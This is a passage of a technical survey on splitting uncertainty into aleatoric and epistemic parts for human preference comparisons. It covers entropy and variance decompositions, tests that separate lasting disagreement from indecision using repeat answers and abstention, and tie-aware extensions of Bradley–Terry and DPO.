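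*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived both splits for neural networks with uncertain weights. According to *probly* (2026), the entropy split is standard practice in deep learning. It gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty for the never-compared pair, and 0.0007 and 0.9993 bits for the 500–500 pair.

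In the Gaussian process model, *p* = Φ(*g*), where *g* is the utility difference in units of judgment noise, with posterior mean *m* and variance *s*². The total entropy follows directly from the predicted chance. The expected entropy has no exact formula, but Houlsby and colleagues noticed that *h*(Φ(*g*)) is almost exactly a bell curve, $\exp(-g^2/(\pi\ln 2))$, with an error of less than 0.003 everywhere. Averaging one bell curve over another is easy, and gives

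$$E[h(\Phi(g))]\approx\frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(s^2+C^2)}\right),\qquad C^2=\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}\approx 1.09.$$

For example, when *m* = 0 and *s*² = 4, the exponential equals 1 and the fraction is 1.04/2.26, which gives 0.46 bits. Subtracting this from the total of 1 bit leaves 0.54 bits of mutual information. The same calculation works for all four pairs in the earlier table.

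| *m* | *s*² | Predicted chance | Total (bits) | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 3 | 69% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

In the earlier example with *m* = 5 and *s*² = 1, the answer is clear even though the utilities are uncertain. The total uncertainty is under 0.003 bits, so the epistemic part is too.

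The choice between variance and entropy depends on how we score predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after making the best available choice. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a single predicted number, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. The two measures can rank pairs differently because logarithmic loss gives more weight to differences in probability near 0% and 100%. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70 for one pair, and between 0.45 and 0.85 for another. The variance of *p* is 0.013 in both cases, but the mutual information is 0.039 bits for the first pair and 0.043 bits for the second.

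### The aleatoric part is an estimate

The table gives the never-compared pair an aleatoric variance of 0.167, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the flat prior. Nobody has compared the pair yet, so this number isn't evidence about the people who will. The true aleatoric variance is 0.02 if *p* is 0.98 and 0.25 if *p* is 0.5.

With no data, the split depends only on what the analyst assumes about preferences in general. A Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, under which most preferences are lopsided, gives an aleatoric part of 0.042 and an epistemic part of 0.208. A Beta(10, 10) prior, under which most are fairly even, gives 0.238 and 0.012. The prediction is 50% in every case.

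The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can also change a great deal as answers come in, even though aleatoric uncertainty is by definition the part that more comparisons won't remove. The estimate starts at 0.167. It falls to 0.071 if the first ten answers all favour one option, or rises to 0.24975 if the first thousand divide evenly.

This dependence is one of the main complaints that Wimmer, Sale and colleagues make in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). They describe the expected entropy as the learner's current best guess at the true aleatoric uncertainty, and point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Under a flat prior the guess is 0.72 bits, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. If an analyst knew that the preference probabilities of many pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same 0.72 would be a well-founded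 average over those pairs.

They also looked for the problem in practice by training image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard data sets. The amount of noise in the images stayed the same, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its final value as the training data grew. In three of the four combinations of data set and method, it started high and fell. This may be partly because each classifier approximated its posterior with only ten networks or samples. But analysts of large models have to rely on similar approximations, so the result matters for them whatever its cause.

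Epistemic estimates are supposed to detect inputs unlike the training data, and aleatoric estimates are supposed to predict noise in human annotators' labels. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that the two kinds of estimate were about equally good at each task. Calling one estimate aleatoric and another epistemic therefore doesn't guarantee that they measure different things.

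### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues have a separate objection to the epistemic term, mutual information. Two analysts could both predict 50% for different reasons. The first has a flat distribution over *p*. The second knows that everybody agrees about the two options but has no idea which one they prefer, so *p* is either 0 or 1. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first analyst and 1 bit, the maximum, for the second. Wimmer and colleagues think this is backwards, because the second analyst clearly knows something and the first may know nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

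Whether that is a fault depends on what the number is meant to measure. The second analyst would learn everything about the pair from a single answer. The first analyst could collect thousands of answers, might well end up with a preference near 60%, and would still be unable to predict the next respondent's answer. The second analyst should therefore have the higher number if it is meant to measure how much more data would improve our predictions. Mutual information is a poor measure of how many possibilities remain open.

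Two of the properties that Wimmer and colleagues ask for also conflict. The first is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for the flat distribution. The second, in its strict version, is that it should increase whenever a distribution spreads out around the same mean. If we push all the probability in the flat distribution out to 0 and 1, half to each end, the mean stays at 0.5 and we get the second analyst's belief. By the second property, this belief should have more epistemic uncertainty than the flat distribution, which contradicts the first, so no measure can satisfy both. Mutual information satisfies the second property, because spreading *p* around a fixed mean lowers the average entropy and leaves the total unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues say that mutual information violates this property, but the two distributions in their example have different means, 0.70 and 0.50, so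 the property doesn't apply to them.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance split on the grounds that it avoids the violations. It avoids one of them, because the variance of *p*, unlike mutual information in the example above, stays the same when the whole distribution shifts sideways. But it doesn't make the flat distribution the most uncertain, since the variance of *p* is 0.083 for the first analyst, whose distribution is flat, and 0.25 for the second.

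In reply to this whole approach, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that analysts should first choose a model and a way of scoring predictions, and that the uncertainty measures follow from those choices. A requirement such as "a sideways shift should change nothing" then becomes a reason to prefer squared error to logarithmic loss, rather than a test every measure must pass.

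Wimmer and colleagues question adding the two parts together. They argue that an ideal measure would assign a completely ignorant learner the maximum total uncertainty and the maximum epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even if people's answers are very noisy. They suggest that this remainder could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The standard entropy split avoids this problem only because it gives an analyst with a flat prior 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty instead of 1. Its two parts do add up to the total, but the aleatoric part is still the best guess described above.

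### Are two terms enough?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the trouble comes from having only two terms. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a model's prediction, the amount by which more data would reduce it, the accuracy of the prediction and the variability of the data. These can differ widely for a pair that nobody has compared. Suppose that the true *p* is 0.98. The prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, people's actual answers have an entropy of 0.14 bits, and unlimited comparisons would reduce the model's uncertainty by 0.86 bits. The mutual information of 0.28 bits equals none of these values. It is the average reduction under the flat prior, with possible reductions ranging from 0 bits if people are evenly divided to 1 bit if they are unanimous.

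The reduction can be negative. With a uniform prior and three wins out of three, the predicted chance of a win in the next comparison is 80%, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If people are in fact evenly divided, further comparisons will raise the entropy toward 1 bit, even though the analyst is learning more about the pair.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested mutual information on simple simulated problems in which they could update the model exactly. With few observations, it was often a poor estimate of the eventual reduction in uncertainty, because it relied on the model's own predictions of future data, which were still inaccurate. The error shrank as the number of observations grew towards 1,000. Mutual information was a better guide to how much could be learned about the parameters from the next observation alone. They propose replacing the two-way split with a more explicit calculation,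 in which the analyst specifies a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data, then estimates how far the expected loss would fall after a given amount of new data.

Alamri and colleagues describe a 2026 defence of the two-way split by Sale and colleagues, who argue that what counts as reducible always depends on a stated setup, and that the criticisms apply to particular formulas or unstated assumptions, not to the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are meaningful once the setup is clear, but add that neither part shows whether the model is right. Their own formula has a third term, "grounding", which measures how far the average prediction is from the true probabilities, but nobody can calculate it from the model alone.

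The 90% cycle from earlier shows why the split needs a third term. With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model's predictions settle at 50%, and the entropy split gives almost no epistemic uncertainty and nearly 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. People's answers have an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from the model's inability to represent a cycle, but the split counts them as noise in people's judgments.

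Alamri and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulated classification problem where the true boundary between the classes was curved. A model limited to straight boundaries remained more uncertain than it should have been, however much data it had. A sufficiently large neural network, trained on plenty of data, did not have this excess uncertainty. An analyst who had varied only the amount of data would have mistaken the excess for aleatoric uncertainty.

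### How the line moves with the model

Two models can also divide the same uncertainty differently without either of them making a worse prediction. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, sets out two assumptions that researchers make about noise. The more common one is the usual Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a fixed reward and that only the answer is random. All the aleatoric uncertainty is then in the answer. We may not know the rewards, but they don't fluctuate, so any uncertainty about them is epistemic. The alternative is that the rewards themselves vary from one judgment to the next, much like the momentary values in Thurstone's model:

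$$R\sim N\big(r(x,y),\tau^2\big),\qquad R'\sim N\big(r(x,y'),\tau'^2\big),\qquad P(y\succ y'\mid R,R')=\sigma(R-R').$$

σ is again the logistic function. Part of the aleatoric uncertainty is now in the rewards, so to predict an answer we must average over their fluctuations, which add noise with a variance of τ² + τ′² to the reward gap. Averaging flattens the S-shaped curve and moves predictions towards 50%, as larger spreads do in Thurstone's model.

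The arithmetic is simplest with the normal link. If the typical gap is 1 and the added noise has a variance of 3, the predicted chance is Φ(1/√(1 + 3)), or 69%. The calculation is the same as for the earlier pair with *m* = 1 and *s*² = 3, where the 3 stood for our uncertainty about a fixed gap. The two models make the same prediction, with 0.89 bits of total uncertainty, but divide those bits differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

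| What the variance of 3 represents | Epistemic | Aleatoric, in the rewards | Aleatoric, in the answer | Prediction after one more answer for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a fixed gap | 0.43 | 0 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Fresh noise at every judgment | 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 69% |

The second row assumes that we know the typical gap and the size of the noise exactly. The 0.43 bits move from one column to another. We can't tell from one answer which description is right, but we can from repeated answers to the same question, because a fixed gap makes them tend to agree. For a single pair, we still can't separate the two aleatoric columns with repeated answers, because half the gap with no reward noise gives the same 69% and puts all 0.89 bits in the answer.

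New information about respondents can also change how much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the earlier example of a pair that split 500 to 500, the analyst might learn that 95% of the 500 younger respondents chose the first option and 95% of the 500 older ones chose the second. Within each group the variance of an answer is only about 0.05, so most of the original variance of 0.25 came from a predictable difference between the groups. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose fall is predictable given enough detail about the throw and counts as random only in a model that omits that detail.

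However, adding features leaves fewer answers in each group. If the analyst used enough features to split the 1,000 answers into 500 groups of two, and gave each group its own flat prior, the epistemic share would rise from 0.1% to 20% in every group. Some uncertainty that had looked like noise would now be ignorance about small groups. A model that shares information between similar respondents would make this increase smaller, but it must assume which respondents are similar.

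Whether epistemic uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the type of data collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more data of the same type but disappears after one observation of another type. Preference data contain a mild version of this when no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, such as drinks and snacks. Another million comparisons within the groups would not reduce the uncertainty about how tea ranks against crisps, but the first few comparisons between the groups would begin to reduce it. That uncertainty is reducible only if someone is willing to ask people to compare drinks with snacks.

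A split is therefore complete only when it is reported with its model and its source of data. For the never-compared pair, consider an analyst who starts from a flat prior and will receive independent answers to this one question from an unchanging population. This analyst expects unlimited answers to lower the variance of the next answer from 0.25 to 0.167. An analyst who will also record each respondent's age can expect the variance to fall further if age is related to preference. An analyst who will receive only comparisons between other, unrelated options should expect no reduction.

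## What an even split can mean, and which data reveal it

For the pair that split 500 to 500, the formulas in the previous section count almost all the uncertainty as aleatoric, but they don't show why people's answers are hard to predict. Suppose the options were a job in law and a job in music, and each of 1,000 people answered once. Everyone might value the jobs equally and pick one arbitrarily. People's views might change from day to day, and half happened to favor law when they answered. Half the people might have a lasting preference for law and the other half for music. Or people might find the jobs incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either, and have chosen one only because the format required an answer.

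Each of these explanations gives an intermediate preference, and another 1,000 people would again split about evenly, but the practical consequences differ. If two groups have lasting and opposite preferences, a careers adviser should offer different jobs to different people. If everyone's views fluctuate, a person's answer today is a poor predictor of what they will want next month. If the jobs are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a person gets. Someone who finds the jobs incomparable may want more time, or may not want an adviser to choose for them.

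### The small-improvement test

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used the same test to tell ties from incomparability. It starts with someone who has no preference between the two jobs but would prefer the law job with an extra £100 a year to the original law job. If the original law job and the music job were equally good, the better-paid law job would have to be better than the music job, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. A person who still has no preference between the better-paid law job and the music job therefore didn't regard the original jobs as equally good. Raz took this pattern to be the mark of incommensurable options. Chang argues that the options may still be comparable, in a fourth relation called parity, distinct from better, worse and equal. The two views predict the same pattern of choices, so "incomparable" covers both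 here.

The test can rule out a tie, but it can't prove incomparability. Someone who suspects that one job is much better, but doesn't know which, would also stay undecided if one job offered an extra £100. That person's indecision is epistemic, and a month's trial in each job might resolve it.

To apply the test to forced choices, we can plot the share of people who choose the improved option against the size of the improvement, δ. If people value the original options equally and their judgments have normal noise of size *s*, the choice curve is

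$$P(\delta)=\Phi(\delta/s).$$

The other explanations give curves of a different shape.

| Reason for the even split | No improvement | δ = 0.2 | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values, little noise (*s* = 0.1) | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal values, a lot of noise (*s* = 2) | 50% | 54% | 69% | 93% |
| Half the people prefer each option by 2 units (*s* = 0.1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
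| Incomparable until one option gains more than 2 units, with random answers until then | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Improving one option in an evenly split pair can help show what the split means. If a precise judge considered the options tied, even a small improvement sharply raises how often the judge chooses the improved option. A noisy judge's choice rate rises gradually with the size of the improvement. For small improvements, this gradual rise is hard to distinguish from no change, since it takes about 600 answers to separate 54% from 50% by two standard errors. Larger improvements make the rise easier to detect.

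The last two rows are identical because a small pay rise won't bring a committed musician into law or settle the choice for someone who can't compare the two jobs. A flat stretch in a population's choice curve could therefore come from lasting disagreement or from incomparability. To find out which, we have to ask the same people again.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what each kind of question can reveal about such cases. They treat every pair of options separately and don't assume that people have utilities. Each respondent has a stable type *z*, which stands for their values, their reading of the task, or anything else about them that lasts. On any one occasion, a person favours the first option, favours the second, or has a "non-binary" response, a category that includes ties, refusals and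 incomparability. Let *a*(*z*) be the probability of a non-binary response for someone of type *z*. Let *m*(*z*) be the probability of favouring the first option minus the probability of favouring the second. Three numbers then describe the population:

$$\mu=E[m(Z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}(m(Z)),\qquad \alpha=E[a(Z)].$$

The letters here have different meanings from those in earlier sections. The direction of the overall preference is μ, which runs from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement is measured by τ, the variance between types, which is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, even if their answers are erratic. The share of non-binary responses is α.

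A forced choice hides the non-binary responses. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who have no preference answer as if they had tossed a fair coin. The coin adds equally to both sides, so

$$P(\text{first option})=\frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

A 70–30 split, for example, means that μ is 0.4. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula.

The split does limit them, however. The probabilities of the three responses add up to 1, so |*m*(*z*)| can't exceed 1 − *a*(*z*). Averaging over types gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Because *m*(*z*) lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the average of *m*(*z*)² is at most 1 − α as well. That average equals μ² + τ, because τ is the variance of *m*(*z*). The feasible region therefore consists of all non-negative values of α and τ that satisfy

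$$|\mu|+\alpha\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^2+\tau+\alpha\le 1.$$

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every point in this region is possible. If everyone in a population has the same tendencies, τ = 0. τ is largest when some people always favour the first option, some always favour the second, and the remaining share α never have a preference. Mixing these two populations gives every value of τ in between. For a 70–30 split, α could be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α.

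For an even split, μ is zero and the region is a triangle. At the corner (τ, α) = (0, 0), everyone has a preference on each occasion, but it changes at random. At (1, 0), the population consists of two equal camps with opposite, fixed preferences. At (0, 1), nobody has a preference. Anonymous forced choices from all three populations look like tosses of a fair coin.

If two populations have the same μ, any set of anonymous forced choices is equally probable under both, so collecting more of these choices can't help tell the populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two error rates of any test between the populations must then add up to 1. The test will therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of them, which is no better than guessing.

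So even with unlimited anonymous forced choices, we would know μ but neither τ nor α. Our ignorance of τ and α is epistemic, because we could reduce it by asking in a different way. But the entropy split in the previous section doesn't include it when the model predicts only the next anonymous answer. The epistemic part then measures how much we would learn from that answer, and once we know μ, we would learn nothing from it about τ or α. An analyst with a million such answers could correctly report almost no epistemic uncertainty about the next stranger's choice and still not know whether the public is indifferent or strongly divided.

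### Asking the same people again

Repeated questions reveal τ. If we code each answer as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The chance of disagreement is therefore (1 − *E*[product])/2.

If the answers come from two different people, they are independent and each has a mean of μ, so the expected product is μ². If both come from one person of type *z*, each has a mean of *m*(*z*). Saravanan and colleagues assume that the two answers are otherwise independent, which makes the expected product *m*(*z*)². Its average over types is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. Therefore

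$$D_{\text{different}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose a pair splits 70–30. Two different people will disagree 42% of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answer 20% of the time, the difference is 22 percentage points, and τ is twice that, or 0.44. If nobody ever changed their answer, τ would be 0.84, the maximum for this split.

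The algebra resembles the variance split in the previous section, because τ is four times the variance of the preference probability across people. But the spread of *p* in that section represented an analyst's uncertainty about a single number, whereas here it reflects differences between people and would remain even if we knew everyone's preference probability.

### Letting people decline to choose

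Repeated forced choices don't reveal α. When a person answers the same comparison twice, the four possible results (first–first, first–second, second–first and second–second) are equally likely whether everyone wavers at random or nobody has a preference and everyone tosses a coin.

A third response, such as "no preference" or "I can't choose", removes this ambiguity. The share of people who use it is α, and μ is the share who choose the first option minus the share who choose the second. But adding this response isn't enough to reveal τ, because one answer per person doesn't show whether that person would give the same answer again.

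| Population | (τ, α) | Forced choices | Same person agrees with own earlier answer | Abstains when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | (0, 0) | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | (1, 0) | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | (0, 1) | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

An analyst needs both repeats and abstention to identify all three populations, because repeats single out only the two firm camps and abstention singles out only the population without preferences. In less extreme cases, measuring one quantity still narrows the range of the other. In the 70–30 example, finding that τ is 0.44 lowers the largest possible α from 0.6 to 0.4.

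Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three groups of 120 questions. In the first group, τ and α were both 0.02, so the right response to disagreement was to treat it as noise. In the second, τ was 0.35 and the right response was to personalise answers. In the third, α was 0.35 and the right response was to ask further questions or abstain. All three groups had the same set of values for μ, so that forced choices could not show which group a question belonged to. Each question had 512 anonymous answers, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of answers with an abstention option. The researchers then classified the questions by whether the estimates of τ and α exceeded 0.15.

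With anonymous answers alone, the rule classified every question as noise and was right for a third of them. With only repeats or only abstention added, it could be right for at most two-thirds, because it left one of the three groups empty. It recovered all three groups only when both were added. The simulation confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about people, since the simulated respondents followed the model exactly.

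Estimating τ for a single question also takes a lot of data. With 64 repeat pairs, a question with an even split and a τ of 0.02 would still exceed the 0.15 cut-off about one time in six. The theorem gives sample sizes sufficient to classify all 360 questions correctly with 95% probability: about 1,300 answers per question with an abstention option, 20,000 repeat pairs and 81,000 anonymous answers. These are cautious upper bounds, but they show that learning τ takes much more data than learning α. Estimating only the average τ over many questions takes very few repeats of each, because the formula for τ/2 also holds for averages.

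### Do people without a preference toss a fair coin?

The fair coin is a favourable assumption for forced choices. If people who have no preference choose the first option with probability λ, the formula for the split becomes

$$P(\text{first option})=\frac{1+\mu+(2\lambda-1)\alpha}{2},$$

and anonymous forced choices no longer determine even μ. Suppose nobody has a preference and everyone falls back on the cheaper option. The data will then show a unanimous preference for it.

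An experiment in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that when people who would rather flip a coin have to choose, their choices often favor one option. Participants saw 15 pairs of hypothetical patients and were asked who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

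| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

If people who would rather have flipped a coin chose either patient with equal probability when forced to answer, splitting the 275 flips equally would predict that the more popular patient gets 77% of the forced votes. The actual figure was 83%. Leaving out the flips predicts 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating indecision (*p* < 0.01). Their test counted all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

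If the groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. The effect was especially strong in the tenth question. When flipping was allowed, 22 people chose one patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped. If the flips had split evenly, the more popular patient would have received 64% of the votes. When people had to choose, 54 out of 60, or 90%, chose that patient.

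McElfresh and colleagues also describe pairs of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. This is close to a small-improvement test, since one patient is slightly better on a single attribute, and it is implausible that participants found such similar patients incomparable. Most could apparently see which patient had the advantage, but may have thought it unfair to let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney. Refusing to choose after a small improvement therefore does not always indicate incomparability. The same pair would also appear to show a near-unanimous preference in forced choices and widespread indecision when people can abstain, so the response format matters too.

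Randomising the order of the options would remove the effect of a habit such as always picking the option on the left, but not the effect of a tendency to fall back on the younger patient or the shorter chatbot answer. If people have different fallback habits, even repeating the question gives misleading results. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half the people always fall back on the cheaper option and half on the more familiar one. Everyone will then repeat their earlier answer, and the estimate of τ will be 1 when the true value is 0.

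### Memory and changes of mind

The repeat method also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first, apart from their stable type. But people may remember what they said and want to be consistent. If a share *r* of repeat answers are copied from memory, the method estimates

$$(1-r)\,\tau+r\,(1-\mu^2)$$

instead of τ. In a population where everyone wavers between two options, for example, the true τ is 0. If people copy half their answers from memory, they will contradict themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the estimate will be 0.5. The wavering population will look as though it contains strong lasting disagreement.

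Longer gaps between repeats make copying less likely. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments with longer gaps, again about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 30 participants in the first and 82 in the second answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some scenarios came up in every session, so the researchers could measure how often people changed their answers. Such data can be used to calculate τ. If different people disagreed about a scenario 50% of the time, and the same people changed their answer between sessions 15% of the time, τ would be 0.7, so most of the disagreement would be lasting.

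A longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe several ways this could happen. After a few difficult comparisons, someone might simplify their rule to save effort, consider more information, or revise their values entirely. They also distinguish two kinds of noise within a person. "Response noise" is greatest when the options' utilities are close. "Preference noise" affects the utilities themselves, as when someone gives more weight to age on one occasion and to dependent children on another.

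With preference noise, the estimate of τ can depend on the time between repeats. If a person's priorities shift from week to week but stay fixed within a session, two answers from the same session will usually agree, and the person's disagreement with others will look persistent. If the repeats are two weeks apart, the same variation will look like noise. An estimate of τ therefore describes what persists over a particular interval, and the analyst should choose an interval that suits the purpose. For example, a hospital setting a ten-year policy needs views that persist beyond a single session, so its repeats should be spread over a longer period.

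### Why people decline to choose

Because α covers every kind of non-binary response, a high value doesn't show whether people see the options as equal, find them incomparable or don't want to answer. Saravanan and colleagues consider replacing the single abstention option with two, "tie" and "incomparable". The answers would then show how large each group is, if people could tell which applied to them. Researchers could also run the small-improvement test on people who abstain. Those who see the options as equal should start to choose once one option is slightly better, while those who find them incomparable should continue to abstain. But some people may abstain for other reasons, as the kidney example shows.

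McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger study to test which reasons fit people's behaviour. They gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each, with the option of flipping a coin, and analysed the 106 who flipped the coin at least once. They fitted five rules to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. In every rule, a person has a utility for each patient, but the rules differ in when the person flips a coin.

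| Condition for flipping a coin | People for whom this rule fitted best |
|---|---|
| The utilities are close | 29 |
| Both utilities are high | 22 |
| The utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both utilities are low | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

For 30 of the other 36 people, the best fit came from a neural network that had largely memorised its training answers. Each rule was fitted to only 20 answers per person, and the rules' typical scores on the test answers were close together, so the counts are a rough guide. The counts still make it doubtful that everyone who abstains sees a near-tie. The last rule is closest to incomparability and did badly, but it is a crude version of that idea. When a patient is better on one feature and worse on another, it ignores how much better, whereas most people would probably choose a patient who is 30 years younger and has one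 more drink a week.

The main statistical models with ties nevertheless assume that people decline to choose because the options are close. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare the two best-known ones, which both extend the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. In terms of the worths $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, their model gives

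$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a+\nu\pi_b}=\sigma(u_a-u_b-\ln\nu),$$

where ln ν is the threshold, and whatever probability remains after both possible wins goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of *a* winning rather than *b* to stay at $\pi_a/\pi_b$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, which isn't the case in Rao and Kupper's. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which leads to

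$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{\pi_a\pi_b}}{\pi_a+\pi_b+2\nu\sqrt{\pi_a\pi_b}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set the tie parameter ν to 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good options tie half the time in both. At a utility gap of 1, the probability of a tie is 42% in Rao and Kupper's model and 47% in Davidson's. At a gap of 3, the probabilities are 11% and 30%.

Both models use answers that a forced choice would hide, but they treat every tie as evidence that the utilities are close. If people abstain because the options are incomparable, fitting the model will wrongly pull the utilities together. Both models also use a single ν for all pairs, so they can't represent one evenly matched pair on which almost everyone abstains and another on which nobody does. These are the cases that α is meant to separate. The small-improvement test can check the threshold account.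 Setting aside random noise, an improvement worth more than twice the threshold must turn any tie into a choice, so if people are still undecided after such an improvement, their indecision needs another explanation.

Developers often discard pairs of responses of similar quality when training language models. Chen and colleagues, who cite Llama 3 as an example, kept such pairs when training models to translate and summarise. The extra pairs made the results worse with ordinary direct preference optimization, which had to treat one response in each pair as the winner, but not with either of the tie models. The "ties" were pairs with similar scores from an automatic measure or a trained model, so the results don't show why people abstain. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents another extension of the Bradley–Terry model with ties for training language models.

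### Choosing from three options

Even an analyst who knows that people disagree may want to know more than τ, such as how many people care strongly about one feature and how many prefer its opposite. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that anonymous comparisons between two options can't settle this either. The paper assumes that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights β that vary from person to person, and that the noise is logistic. If half the population has the weights β and the other half has −β, then when people in one half choose the first response with probability *p*, people in the other half choose it with probability 1 − *p*. The average is 50% for every pair, whatever β is. A population with mild opposite preferences, one with intense opposite preferences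 and one with no preferences would therefore give the same data.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish indifference from opposing preferences. Suppose three responses differ only in how formal they are, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. If the weight on formality is 0 for everyone, each response gets a third of the choices. If it is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, the middle response gets 24%. If the weights are 3 and −3, it gets only 5%, because each half strongly prefers one of the extremes. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) to show that, under mild conditions and with enough variety in the features, such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. One answer per person is enough if the number of people is unlimited.

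Unlike the formula for τ, this result requires the weighted sum and the logistic noise to be right. A choice among three options is also a forced choice. Someone who finds all three responses incomparable and picks one at random looks exactly like someone with a weight of zero, so the method doesn't reveal α.

The proof about two options applies to people who answer only once. Multiple answers linked to each person would distinguish mild from intense opposite preferences, because people with intense preferences answer more consistently. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a training method, EM-DPO, that uses such links. It starts with one copy of a language model for each supposed type of annotator. It then estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well the copies predict that person's answers, retrains the copies with the answers weighted by those probabilities,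 and repeats both steps.

Developers who want to maximise average utility have a further reason to collect other kinds of data, since anonymous comparisons don't reveal average utility when people differ, as we saw earlier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the average gap in reward doesn't even determine how often people choose each response. Suppose half the population prefers a response by 4 units and the other half prefers the alternative by 2. The average gap is 1, which would correspond to a 73% preference in the Bradley–Terry model, but only 55% of people would choose the response.

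*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to answer, which doesn't require extra questions. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could help distinguish two firm camps from a nearly indifferent population. They may be less useful for distinguishing ties from incomparability, since both can make people slow to answer.

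## Choosing which comparison to ask next

An analyst who can choose the next comparison wants the most informative answer. One simple approach, uncertainty sampling, is to ask about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. This method uses only the total uncertainty, so it wastes questions when people's answers are noisy.

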